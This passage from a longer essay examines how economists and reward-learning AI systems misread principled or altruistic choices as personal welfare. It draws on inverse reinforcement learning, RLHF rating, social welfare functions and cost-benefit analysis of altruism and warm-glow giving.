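In his 2016 paper, Bernheim says the least problematic way to get usable results is to assume that people don't care about the experience of choosing, except as it affects what they choose. That is probably harmless when someone is choosing between a salad and a sandwich, but much less so when they are deciding whether to give, because guilt and pride can matter a great deal. He and his colleagues have since proposed asking people what they would feel under each outcome, then using their choices to estimate how much weight they put on each feeling. They tried this method in an experiment on sharing money. If Norma reports guilt when she chooses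 to keep everything, but not when someone else assigns it to her, they can detect her wish to be spared the choice. But the method assumes that people ultimately care only about their own mental states, so it is less suited to Ruth if she gives simply because she thinks she should. It would attribute her giving to whatever feelings happened to accompany it.

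## What reward-learning AI infers from principled choices

It is hard to write down exactly what an AI system should try to achieve. For example, nobody has a formula for how well a robot has scrambled an egg. Reward learning avoids the need for one. A program called the learner uses people's choices to work out a numerical score, or reward, that would explain those choices. Engineers then train a system to get as much of that reward as it can.

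Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare economists' models of choices over time with inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of reward learning that works from observed actions. The two fields separately developed nearly the same equations. Economists mostly want to predict how a new policy would affect people's behaviour and welfare, while computer scientists mostly want to train machines. In both fields, many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, and choices made on principle are a simple example.

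### From choices to a score

In the usual model, the odds that a person chooses an option rise exponentially with its reward. For the woman choosing between a hospital and a tobacco firm,

P(hospital) ÷ P(tobacco) = e^(R_hospital − R_tobacco).

If the two jobs have equal rewards, she is equally likely to take either. Each extra unit of reward for the hospital multiplies the odds of her choosing it by e, or about 2.7. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the most common model of imperfect choice in AI research. The full version multiplies every reward by a number β, which measures how reliably people choose the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best. We can take β to be 1.

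Suppose she receives many pairs of offers like the original one and takes the hospital job in 88% of them. The odds are 88 to 12, or about 7.3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 7.3 is about 2. The learner therefore infers that the hospital job's reward is about 2 higher than the other job's.

Like the £15,000 a year that she gave up in salary, this figure doesn't separate her welfare from her principle. If d is how much better off the hospital job leaves her, salary included, and m is the weight of her commitment, then

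d + m = 2.

A welfare gain of 2 with no commitment fits her choices exactly as well as a welfare loss of 1 with a commitment worth 3. With ten thousand more offers, the learner could estimate the total of 2 more precisely, but it still couldn't determine how much of that total is welfare and how much is commitment.

The model also has to account for the 12% of cases in which she takes the tobacco job. Economists usually suppose she noticed something they couldn't see, such as a hospital two hours from her home. AI researchers more often treat these choices as random error. Under either interpretation, the model doesn't distinguish her principle from her other reasons.

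Steadfast people get especially high scores. If the woman took the hospital job in 99% of offers, the learner would infer an advantage of 4.6, and at 99.9% it would infer 6.9. If she never took a tobacco job, a higher score would always fit her behaviour slightly better, so no finite score would fit best. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) excludes perfectly consistent people from its analysis because a learner needs some randomness to identify the reward. It also points out that someone who chooses less randomly than the learner assumes looks exactly like someone with larger rewards. The woman's high score might therefore mean that she loves the hospital, has a firm principle, or just rarely makes slips.

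### Why more observation doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person by a reward and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward.

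Suppose the woman always takes the hospital job. It may have the higher reward, and she chooses well. It may have the lower reward, and she reliably picks the worst option. Or both jobs may have a reward of zero, and she would go to the hospital whatever the rewards were. All three explanations fit everything she does, so watching her in new situations won't rule any of them out.

Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a reward and a planner. They argued that the absurd explanations are among the simplest, because a programmer can construct them directly from the record of behaviour. A sensible account takes a longer program because it has to describe the person's actual biases. Reversing the sign of the reward in a sensible account and having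 the planner minimise it also fits the behaviour equally well and adds very little length.

We can put the woman's principle in either her reward or her planner. If it is in her reward, the hospital has an advantage of 2 and she is choosing well. If her reward is only her own welfare, the hospital has a disadvantage of 1, and her planner adds 3 for avoiding tobacco before she decides. Hausman would count the principle as part of what she prefers, which is closer to the first description, while Sen's separate welfare ranking is closer to the second. An observer who sees only her choices has no reason to favour either description.

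Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative" assumptions about people, which it can't get from observation. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. They also often agree about when someone has made a sacrifice. The woman's friends may be quite sure that she gave something up, because they know what she enjoys and have heard her talk about the tobacco industry.

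Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. Under this assumption, it is implausible that someone reliably picks the worst option, and a learner can treat a choice as stronger evidence when the person has thought about it for longer. That is sensible if the aim is to learn what the person would endorse, but a month's thought doesn't make a principled refusal better evidence of what benefits her.

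Much of the work on inaccurate models of human choice tries to account for people's failure to get what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites studies that improved reward inference by modelling people's uncertainty or learning how they fall short of the best choice. Those studies assumed that a person's way of choosing stays fixed. The 2026 paper instead allows the person to learn over time, which would help with someone who took a hospital job before finding out about the night shifts. But a commitment isn't a mistake, so even a perfect model of the woman's mistakes would leave d and m unknown.

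A learner can estimate some quantities without solving the problem. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that behaviour can identify a quantity if every reward that fits the behaviour gives the same value for it. The probability that she will accept the next hospital offer is one such quantity, since it is 88% however we divide the total between welfare and principle. Her behaviour doesn't identify her gain in welfare, which could be 2 or −1. Analysts sometimes choose among rewards by convention, for example by giving an outside option a reward of zero. We could set the reward for unemployment to zero and measure both jobs against it, but each job's score would still combine her welfare with her principle.

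### When the error does harm

The error is fairly harmless when a system only helps someone do what she would have chosen anyway. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned from 110 million Google Maps trips how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and that improved the quality of route recommendations by 16–24%. A driver might take the long way round because she likes the view or because she thinks it wrong to speed past a primary school. An app that suggests the longer route is useful to her either way. A job site could likewise put hospital vacancies at the top of the woman's list without knowing why she prefers them.

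*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* formalizes this point by considering a person who demonstrates a task while acting on a reward slightly different from the true one. In new settings, the learned reward performs about as well as the person would, apart from estimation error. If the "true" reward is the woman's own welfare, a system that learns from her will be as willing to sacrifice her welfare as she is. She may want that from an assistant, but it makes the learned reward a poor measure of her welfare.

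Economists use such scores to measure welfare. In a study that Rawat and Rust discuss, economists inferred Danes' preferences from the cars they bought and sold, and calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol would make most citizens better off. Probably few Danes choose a car mainly on principle, so inferring welfare from their choices may be reasonable. It would be much less reasonable for a scheme that moved 100 people like the woman from tobacco firms to hospitals. An economist who treated their scores as benefits would record a gain of 200, even though the 100 people had lost a total of 100.

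A learner can also go wrong by applying the score to a new setting. Suppose it records each job's salary but not the industry. In its data, the woman keeps choosing £45,000 over £60,000. If reward is k times the salary in thousands of pounds, then

15k = −2, so k ≈ −0.13.

The learner infers that she dislikes pay. If two hospitals offer her identical work, one for £45,000 and the other for £60,000, it predicts that she will take the better-paid job only 12% of the time. A system negotiating for her might try to lower her salary. The inference would be accurate for the woman whose family taught her to avoid high pay, but it is absurd for anyone else.

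Recording the industry helps only if pay and industry vary separately. Suppose a biscuit company offers her the same work at both salaries, and she takes the £60,000 offer 82% of the time. The odds are about 4.6 to 1, which gives the higher salary an advantage of 1.5, so k is 0.1. The tobacco job also pays £15,000 more than the hospital job but scores 2 less, so the other differences between them must count for −3.5. The learner can now predict sensibly what she will do if the hospital raises its pay. But the −3.5 still combines her principle with any distress and how much she likes the work itself.

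Some principles are harder to record as features of a job. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the usual kind of reward function, which scores each moment separately, can't easily represent a wish to keep a promise. If the woman promised her father, who died of lung cancer, that she would never work for a tobacco firm, the learner would have to include that promise in its description of her present situation.

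Adding different people's scores together causes another problem. Suppose a careers service has one hospital job and one tobacco job to fill, and the woman and a man called Dev have both applied. Dev enjoys hospital work and chooses it in 73% of comparable offers, so his reward advantage is 1, all of it welfare. If a unit of reward means the same for both of them, a service that maximises the total score will give the hospital job to the woman, because her reward advantage is 2. But she loses 1 in welfare by taking it, while Dev would have gained 1. Sending her to the tobacco firm against her conscience seems harsh, so perhaps her principle should count for something. If so, the service should say that it is giving weight to her principle, and should not record that weight as a benefit to her.

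Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, added up scores of this kind. They used data on people's choices about who should get a kidney, where donated food should go, whom a vehicle should spare in trolley problems, and which chatbot answer was better. They fitted a reward to each person's choices with the same exponential model. They then defined a person's welfare under an algorithm as how well its decisions score on that person's reward, compared with choosing at random, and looked for algorithms that maximise the sum of everyone's welfare.

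In the kidney case, someone who thinks younger patients should come first therefore has higher "welfare" when the algorithm favours younger patients, although she isn't waiting for a kidney. The sum leaves out the patients' own welfare. The paper also studies algorithms that keep everyone's welfare above a minimum, which it describes as limiting harm. For the kidney data, this means the algorithm can't depart too far from any participant's opinions. That may be a good way to settle moral disagreements fairly, but it is a different aim from protecting people from harm. The paper's stated limitations concern its mathematical assumptions and don't mention this difference.

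### What people's ratings of chatbots measure

Chatbot developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a chatbot's answers, the learner fits a reward to their comparisons, and developers train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The learner usually uses the same exponential formula, with "she rated A above B" in place of "she took job A".

Raters mostly judge answers to other people's questions. A rater might compare two replies to someone who wants to get out of a parking fine. One reply invents a medical emergency, and she finds it funnier, but her instructions are to value truthfulness, so she rates the honest one higher. We learn little from her rating about which answer would benefit her. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, such ratings are typically judgements of how good something is of its kind, such as how well a reply follows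 instructions. They are neither the rater's preferences as a user nor her view of what is best overall.

The wording of the question therefore matters a great deal. In an example from the same paper, most users say they would personally enjoy a chatbot that can produce copyrighted short stories. That answer is enough if we only want to know what would please them. But many might answer differently if asked what the chatbot should do, because that question also requires considering the people who wrote the stories.

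Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three roles that raters can have. They can apply the designers' own standards to new cases, supply independent evidence about facts or public opinion, or decide on behalf of the public what a system should do. OpenAI's researchers stated in their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, that they were training the model to match their own preferences. They selected raters partly by how often the raters agreed with them, with a soft cut-off at 75%. Anthropic's researchers, in a paper the same year, mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which Coyne reads as asking the raters for evidence. Raters in these three roles do not report how much an answer improves their own lives.

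Instructions can leave raters unsure what their role is. OpenAI asked raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a rater might apply company policy, her own standards or those of her community. He recommends splitting the task into separate questions and deciding what role raters should have in each. Splitting the task could also help separate benefit from principle, because developers could ask users whether an answer helped them and ask a representative group whether a chatbot ought to give it.

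Some ratings may not express any stable view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets and found that raters' inconsistencies were skewed in particular directions, so they wouldn't cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Even consistent ratings need not be about the rater's own good.

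### Proposals to replace preference as the target

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes several things an AI system could try to follow, including a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if rational and informed, and her wellbeing. For the woman with two job offers, revealed and informed preferences both favour the hospital, since she already knows the facts, but her wellbeing may favour the tobacco firm. If so, a system that pursued only her wellbeing would keep pushing her towards work she thinks is wrong. Gabriel observes that an action such as stealing can be in someone's interest even though they have no right to do it. He prefers to align AI with moral principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair, and such principles can allow for both a person's directions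 and her interests.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed that machines should aim to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain about what those preferences are. He dealt with altruism by dividing a person's utility into two parts:

Alice's utility = Alice's wellbeing + c × Bob's wellbeing.

The number c is positive if Alice cares about Bob and negative if she envies him or wishes him harm. This formula separates Alice's own wellbeing from her concern for Bob, which a single score does not. A learner could estimate c from how much money Alice will give up to help Bob, though the estimate would depend on how much she enjoys giving.

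Russell's formula leaves out principles that aren't about anyone's wellbeing. Suppose the woman knows that her refusal will make no difference to smokers, because the tobacco firm will hire someone equally capable instead. Smokers' wellbeing then can't explain her choice. A learner using the formula would have to attribute the whole advantage of 2 to her own wellbeing, even though her choice leaves her worse off by 1.

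Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give up preferences as the target. They think the people an AI system affects should agree on standards appropriate to its role, and the system should meet those standards. A good assistant would respect a user's values and her right to make hard choices, and would refuse to help her harm others. Such an assistant could help the woman compare the two jobs without deciding whether her score of 2 is a benefit. However, people disagree about what makes a good assistant, and somebody has to settle the standards. The assistant would also need a view about her welfare if she asked, "Would I be happier at the tobacco firm?"

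To understand individual users, they suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates her options by separate values, such as pay and honesty, then weighs these values against each other if she can, and then chooses. The model would then represent her principle separately. They concede that choices alone may reveal too little about these values, and suggest also using what language models have learned about what words like "honesty" mean.

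Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose "thick models of value" in *Full-Stack Alignment*. These models place some limits on what can count as a value and represent people's reasons for holding it. They object that preferences mix values with addictions, impulses and social pressure. Someone who puts her career before her relationships looks the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to other people's expectations. One method they describe uses a language model to interview people about difficult choices and ask what they pay attention to when making them. Such an interview could distinguish two people whose choices look alike. The woman who refuses on principle might talk about honest work, while the woman who avoids high pay might say that her family would disapprove.

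It is less clear that an interview could show which of them is better off. Some of the theories that Edelman and colleagues draw on count something as a value only if it is part of living well. If honest work is one of the woman's values in this sense, acting on it is part of a good life for her, and it is harder to say that she sacrificed her welfare. Other thick models define wellbeing separately from values, by what a person is able to do and be, so she could still have sacrificed her welfare. The paper describes thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

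Companies' published guidance for their chatbots already distinguishes what users ask for from what is good for them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* states that the company aims for responses that benefit the user, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that Anthropic wants its model Claude to consider a user's immediate request, deeper goals, unstated standards, right to make decisions about her own life, and long-term wellbeing. Claude should care about her wellbeing "without being paternalistic or dishonest".

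Suppose the woman asks Claude to help her write a letter turning down the tobacco firm. Her request and her right to decide are both reasons to write it. Concern for her wellbeing might be a reason to mention the £15,000 a year first, in case she hasn't thought about it. If she replies that she has, and that she couldn't do that kind of work, Claude can write a good letter without treating her refusal as proof that she will be happier at the hospital. The constitution gives no formula for weighing these reasons and mostly relies on Claude's judgement. It also acknowledges that training is difficult and Claude may not always behave as it describes.

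## Whether concern for others should count in social welfare

Most policies affect many people, so economists who judge them need a social welfare function, a rule that combines individuals' welfare or preferences into one ranking of social outcomes. The simplest rule is addition, but an economist could add up either how well each person fares or how far each outcome satisfies people's whole preferences, which may include their affection for friends, their dislike of neighbours and their views about justice. The two totals would agree if everyone were well informed and cared only about themselves, but when people care about each other, the two totals can be highest under different policies.

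### Counting one person twice and another not at all

Suppose a government can give 10 units of welfare to Clara or 12 to Ben. Neither option affects Ann's welfare, but Ann is fond of Clara and gives Clara's welfare half the weight of her own.

| | Help Clara | Help Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of welfare | 10 | 12 |
| Sum of preferences | 10 + (0.5 × 10) = 15 | 12 |

Adding up welfare favours Ben, while adding up preferences favours Clara. The sum of preferences counts Clara's 10 units once as her own welfare and again, at half weight, through Ann's concern for her, but it counts Ben's welfare only once because nobody else is fond of him.

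In an example from Ng (1999), *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, counting a woman's concern for a man works against her. The man cares only about himself, and she gives his welfare half the weight of her own. Policy x would leave him at 2 and her at 7, and policy y would leave him at 6 and her at 2. Adding welfare favours x, by 9 to 8. Her own preferences put x at 7 + 1 = 8 and y at 2 + 3 = 5, so adding preferences favours y, by 11 to 10. She prefers x, but including her concern for him gives y the higher total. Giving extra weight to the welfare of whoever is worse off would still favour x, because the worse-off person is at 2 under both policies and the other person is at 7 under x but 6 under y.

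One might reply that if she cares about him and he doesn't care about her, his welfare should count for more. Ng answers by pointing to parents, most of whom care so much about their children that the law leaves family decisions to them. Laws against neglect apply when parents care too little, but they are meant to give the children's welfare the same weight as the parents', not more.

Adding preferences can also leave a person's welfare out of the total. Suppose a husband ranks outcomes by his own welfare, and his wife ranks them by his welfare too, perhaps because her upbringing taught her to put herself last. If H is his welfare, the sum of their preferences is 2H, which doesn't include her welfare. Say that moving house for his career would leave him at 6 and her at 1, while staying would leave him at 5 and her at 9. Adding preferences favours moving by 12 to 10, while adding welfare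 favours staying by 14 to 7. She might reasonably resent an official who overruled her, but that is a complaint about who should decide, and it doesn't make the move good for her.

### Felt and unfelt concern

Ng would count the kind of altruism he calls "minding", which is close to Sen's sympathy, because a person's unhappiness at other people's suffering is part of her own welfare. He would leave out "concerning", a kind of altruism that involves no feeling and overlaps with commitment, because the sum of everyone's welfare already includes the welfare of the people she is concerned about.

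Suppose one of two people must die, and they are alike except that one has no close friends and the other has many relatives who love her. Most people would hope the second survives, because her death would cause more grief. The relatives' suffering is a separate harm from the death, so counting it isn't double counting.

Economists have told Ng that unfelt concern can't exist because anyone who chooses to help must be happier for it. He replies with a thought experiment in which the Devil gives you two seconds to press one of two buttons. The first gives you 1,000 trillion units of happiness and sends everyone else on earth to hell. The second gives you 999 trillion and everyone else a very pleasant life. You will forget the choice at once, so you can't feel guilty or proud. Ng thinks most people would press the second button, although it is worse for them. The example shows that unfelt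 concern is possible, but not how common it is. Ng thinks that much apparent concern is minding.

The case for leaving out unfelt concern applies to Ann because she is concerned for someone whose welfare is already in the sum. But if the woman who refused the tobacco job knew that her refusal would make no difference to smokers, counting her principle wouldn't count anyone's welfare twice, so the case doesn't apply to her. Ng says preferences can differ from welfare because of ignorance, concern for others' welfare or irrationality, and he defines irrationality as whatever the first two don't cover. By that definition her refusal is irrational, which is hard to accept. A better reason for leaving her principle out is that the sum is supposed to measure how people fare, but someone who thinks welfare is the satisfaction of desires will want an argument for that.

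A worse problem with counting felt concern is that prejudiced feelings count too. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that they find it very disagreeable merely to know that a minority lives among them. They feel this discomfort, so on Ng's principle it counts in favour of removing the minority. Ng accepts that governments may have to disregard such feelings because of practical difficulties and bad side effects. Many people would say that the feelings shouldn't count even without those problems.

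### Leaving out hostile preferences

R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, thought cases like Williams's were too unrealistic to test a moral theory, since no actual Nazi's desires were strong enough to outweigh the victims' suffering. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, replies that weak desires are enough if many people have them. Suppose expelling 100 victims reduces the welfare of each by 1,000 units, for a total of 100,000, and pleases each bigot by 0.01 units. The expulsion would then be justified if there were more than 10 million bigots. Discounting their pleasure by 90% only raises this threshold to 100 million, and removing it requires giving their pleasure no weight at all.

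The economist John Harsanyi excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the sum. He held that utilitarian duties rest on general goodwill towards other people, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. The spiteful man still belongs to the moral community, "but not with his whole personality". At first Harsanyi kept people's kinder feelings for family and friends in the sum, so Clara would still have beaten Ben. Later he came to think that all preferences about how other people fare should be excluded.

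He took this later view from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about the goods and opportunities a person enjoys himself, from external preferences, which are about the goods and opportunities other people get. A white applicant to a law school that excludes black students might favour the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. Dworkin objected to counting external preferences because a person's prospects would then depend on how much other people liked or respected him, as happens to Ben.

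H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring external preferences is a form of undercounting, because it denies equal concern to the people who have them. Dworkin later said he had meant "double counting" as a summary of his argument, not as the argument itself. Hart's objection would be strong if the sum were a vote, because Ann is as entitled to a vote as anyone else, but it is weaker if the sum measures how people fare, because Ann fares equally well whichever policy the government picks.

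Dworkin also argued that a Nazi's political preferences contradict the principle of weighing everyone equally, so a utilitarian can't be neutral about them. Chang doubts that there is a contradiction. A utilitarian can think a view is false and still count the satisfaction of people who hold it, although she is then partly surveying what others believe when she should be working out what is right. Dworkin's argument would also exclude the preferences of everyone who holds a rival theory of justice, however humane. It doesn't apply to Ann, because her fondness for Clara isn't a theory of justice.

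Robert Goodin proposed filtering out certain preferences before adding up the rest, a practice he called "laundering preferences". He thought we could infer which kinds can count from the decision to add up preferences. But that decision is compatible with Harsanyi's appeal to goodwill, Dworkin's to equal respect and Ng's to happiness, which lead to different filters. Ng objects that excluding all external preferences would ignore a mother's sorrow at her child's death, even though that sorrow could be worse for her than starving.

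### Principles about one's own life

Dworkin's distinction is awkward when people's moral views shape what they want for themselves. Dworkin would exclude an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others can have more, because it depends on a view about what others should have. Chang points out that a planner who followed this rule would see environmentalists' recycling as a distortion and have a reason to discourage it. He also quotes the economist Michael Hanemann, who observed that nobody estimating the demand for fish had ever proposed leaving out Catholics because they ate it out of duty.

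Chang instead proposes excluding preferences about how other people should live but keeping preferences about one's own life, even those that rest on moral, political or altruistic views. The woman's wish not to sell tobacco would count, but her wish that nobody else sell it would not. Overvold drew a similar line in his account of what benefits a person. Chang's reason for drawing it is respect for people's right to decide what to value, and the proposal is attractive as a way of respecting choices. But it can count the woman's principled refusal as a social gain even when nobody is happier, so the total no longer measures how well people are doing.

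A different objection comes from Sen. Most economists accept the Pareto principle, which in its weak form holds that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the preferred outcome is better. Sen imagined a prude and a lewd man with one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. If only personal preferences count, the lewd man should read it, because he wants to and the prude doesn't. But the prude would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it, and the lewd man would rather see the prude shocked than read it himself. Both prefer that the prude read it, so a rule that ignores external preferences picks an outcome they both like less.

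Chang would count external preferences when everyone agrees, and exclude them only when people's interests conflict. The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell find this odd because a trivial change can determine which preferences count. Suppose a new law would benefit everyone, including one man who would gain a penny. External preferences would then count, but they would be excluded if he lost a penny instead. Chang replies that the second case is different because someone now loses and can complain of unfairness. That explains why the penny might matter a little, but not why it should decide whether millions of other people's preferences count.

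Sen added that the two men might refuse to swap because they believe in minding their own business, even if swapping would make them both happier. Chang thinks the Pareto principle loses its moral force when the people it is meant to benefit would, all things considered, rather go without the benefit. He is probably right that nobody should force the swap on them. But their refusal is a case of commitment, and it leaves both less happy than they could have been.

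### Counting everything people care about

Manski (2025), in *What is the General Welfare?*, argues for including much more. He criticises economists for assuming that people care only about what happens to themselves. People may also care about inequality, or hold deontological preferences, which are about actions and rules as well as their results. A taxpayer might want the law to treat equals equally, or courts to follow due process, even if another system would leave her richer. Manski thinks economists who omit such preferences replace society's values with their own. Sen called it restrictive to judge society by individuals' welfare alone. Manski finds this puzzling because people can seek anything, including justice.

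Manski's argument is strongest as an account of what a democracy should pay attention to. If most citizens would accept slower growth in return for fairer courts, an adviser who reports only their incomes has missed something they want from government. But Manski uses "personal welfare" for whatever people prefer, and a citizen who wants fair courts for strangers may be no better off when strangers get them. Sen complained about this ambiguity in the 1970s.

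Manski's approach also lets in preferences for discrimination, which he acknowledges some people have. He doubts that simple addition will work where people disagree deeply, and considers two other rules. Maximin picks the policy under which the least satisfied person is as satisfied as possible. Minimax regret picks the policy that minimizes the largest shortfall anyone suffers from the outcome they would like best. Both rules protect individuals from extreme losses, but neither depends on how many people hold each view. They also wouldn't help the wife who ranks everything by her husband's welfare. She and her husband both score moving at 6 and staying at 5, so both rules choose the move, which leaves her own welfare at 1.

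### Altruism in cost-benefit analysis

Cost-benefit analysts have to decide whether to include what people would pay for the sake of others. The sums can be large. In a survey in Greensboro, North Carolina, residents said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as for themselves alone.

In *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, Bergstrom (2004) explains the problem using the example of two flatmates who are fond of each other. A larger flat would give Alice a study worth $100 a month to her and Bob a lounge worth $100 a month to him. Each would also pay $50 a month for the other to have a room. The extra rent is $250 a month. If an analyst asks what the larger flat is worth to each of them, both answer $150, and the analyst recommends it because the $300 total exceeds the extra rent.

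But if they split the rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100, and each is also sorry that the other has lost $25. The analyst counted their pleasure in each other's rooms but forgot their concern about each other's rent. If each gives the other's gains and losses half weight, the full cost is the $250 rent plus $62.50 for each person's concern about the other's share. That comes to $375, which is more than the full benefit of $300. Their concern for each other multiplies both the benefit and the cost by 1.5, so comparing the $200 that the rooms are worth to their users with the $250 rent gives the same answer. They should take the flat only if the extra rent is below $200.

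The result depends on the kind of altruism people have. Alice must care about Bob's welfare as he sees it, including what he loses by paying. Bergstrom proves that if people care about each other in this way and their private values add up to more than the cost, the cost can be shared so that everyone is better off by their own altruistic standards.

A project that fails this test might still please everyone. Suppose Alice cares twice as much about Bob as about herself, Bob cares only about himself, and a lounge that only Bob would use is worth $100 to him but costs $120. If they pay $60 each, Bob gains $40, and Alice counts that as $80, which exceeds her $60. But they would both be happier if Alice gave Bob the $60 instead. Bergstrom therefore adds the condition that no transfer of money alone would please everyone. With some standard assumptions about diminishing returns, private values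 are then a reliable guide to whether a society should have more or less of a public good. Even under these conditions, a large project that fails the test may still be a good idea.

The economist Paul Milgrom also held that analysts should add up only private values. Hanemann disagreed, arguing that altruism is as legitimate a reason for valuing something as any other. When altruism is pure, this objection doesn't refute Bergstrom's argument, because the argument doesn't treat altruism as illegitimate. It only requires analysts who count concern for other people's benefits to also count concern for the costs those people bear.

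Altruism is often narrower than that. Jones-Lee (1991), in *Altruism and the Value of Other People's Safety*, shows that analysts should count people's full willingness to pay for others' safety if and only if safety is the only aspect of others' welfare those people care about. Suppose a crash barrier would protect only Bob. It is worth $100 to him and costs $130. Alice would pay $50 for his safety but doesn't care how much money he has left. If Bob pays $95 and Alice pays $35, each pays less than the barrier is worth to them, so analysts should count the full $150. If Alice instead cared about Bob's overall welfare, at half weight, his net gain of $5 would be worth only $2.50 to her, less than her $35 share, and no other division of the cost would benefit them both.

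Real concern may lie between these two cases, or people may care more about others' wealth than about others' safety. If they do, standard analysis overvalues saving lives, as Long points out in *Estimating an Altruism-Adjusted Measure of the Value of a Statistical Life*. Dickie (2018) says in *Self-protection, altruism and the value of statistical life* that even safety-focused altruism should not count if public safety measures perfectly replace the precautions people would have taken for themselves.

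In *Citizen preferences and BCA*, Beeson proposes a measure that can handle both kinds of altruism. It is based on what people would pay if they didn't know what position in society they would have. For Alice and Bob, the measure gives $200 if they care equally about each other's rooms and rent, and $300 if they care only about the rooms.

All these rules identify projects that people would prefer, but those projects may not make them better off. If Alice feels nothing when the barrier goes up, she is $35 poorer and no happier. Bob gains $5, so between them they lose $30. The barrier should therefore be built under a rule based on their preferences, but not under one that adds up their welfare.

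The double-counting objection doesn't apply when people care about something that isn't in the sum, such as a rare bird. Bergstrom discusses surveys that ask what a household would pay to increase the number of whooping cranes by a tenth. People may answer as if the result depended on their contribution alone, or as if everyone's taxes would rise, and he thinks only the second answer belongs in the analysis. Sunstein (2025) suggests that people might pay far more to protect a species if many others were paying too, because paying alone seems futile. When researchers went back to people who had said they would pay to restore animal populations, about 40% said they wanted to do their fair share, which sounds more like commitment than a benefit to themselves.

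In *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2017), Posner and Sunstein argue that American agencies should count people's moral values because people lose welfare when a policy compromises those values. They propose to measure this loss by what people would pay, though they accept that it isn't the main reason to protect moral values. The proposal suits someone who would pay $40 to save the cranes because losing them would make her miserable. But another person might pay the same $40 because she thinks she ought to, and not be upset if the cranes died out. Her $40 shows how strongly she supports the policy, and an agency could report it as support without calling it a benefit to her.

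### The pleasure of giving and the tax system

Many governments give tax relief on donations, and whether the relief is worthwhile can depend on the donor's "warm glow", the pleasure of giving. Suppose Priya would give £100 to a food bank if it cost her no more than £80. A rebate of £25 lowers the cost to £75, so she gives. If she gives purely for the pleasure, it is worth £80 to her, and if a pound is worth the same to everyone, the gains and losses are:

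- Priya: 80 − 75 = +5
- the food bank's clients: +100
- other taxpayers: −25
- total: +80

If we leave out the warm glow, the total is −75 + 100 − 25 = 0. The rebate then only transfers money, which the government could also do by taxing people and paying the food bank itself. Counting warm glow therefore gives the government a reason to subsidise gifts instead of spending the money directly.

On Ng's view, the £80 should count because it is a benefit Priya feels, separate from the clients' meals. Chang describes a similar case from Kaplow and Shavell, in which an opera singer wouldn't perform for her fee alone but does because she loves pleasing an audience. A theory that ignored this pleasure would imply that she shouldn't sing. It would also be strange to count Priya's enjoyment of a concert but ignore her enjoyment of giving.

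But counting warm glow can make charity look better than it is for the people who need it. Suppose fundraising costs mean that only £60 of Priya's gift reaches the clients. The gift still scores 5 + 60 − 25 = 40, while a government grant that took £100 in tax and delivered all of it would score 0. The gift scores higher because Priya enjoys feeding the clients, even though they get £40 less. A defender of warm glow can reply that a pound is worth more to a hungry person. If it is worth three times as much, the grant scores 300 − 100 = 200 and the gift scores 5 + 180 − 25 = 160. The grant scores higher whenever a pound is worth more than twice as much to the clients as to the taxpayers. The objection is therefore less serious for food banks than for gifts to an opera house.

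Inferring the £80 from Priya's gift is also risky. If she gives from duty and feels no glow, she is £75 worse off and the total is 0. If she gives because a collector on her doorstep makes her feel guilty, she would pay £80 to escape the guilt, and she might have preferred that he hadn't come. A tax economist who wants to count warm glow needs evidence of how givers feel, which experimenters have tried to collect.

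A donor might also care about a result that gives him no feeling of satisfaction. Bernheim and Taubinsky imagine Norman, who pays an extra $100 in tax for families made homeless by a flood. He would gladly have given the money, but he never hears about the flood and assumes the government has wasted his money. The tax makes him worse off if welfare consists of pleasant states of mind, but better off if it consists of getting what he wants. They suggest using Norman's own preferences to determine how much his awareness matters, but admit that it would be hard to ask him about this without telling him about the flood. If unfelt satisfaction does count, the benefits of a direct grant can also include satisfying altruistic taxpayers' preferences. The rebate then keeps its advantage only for donors like Priya, who want to give the money themselves.

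## Experiments that measure the welfare of people who give

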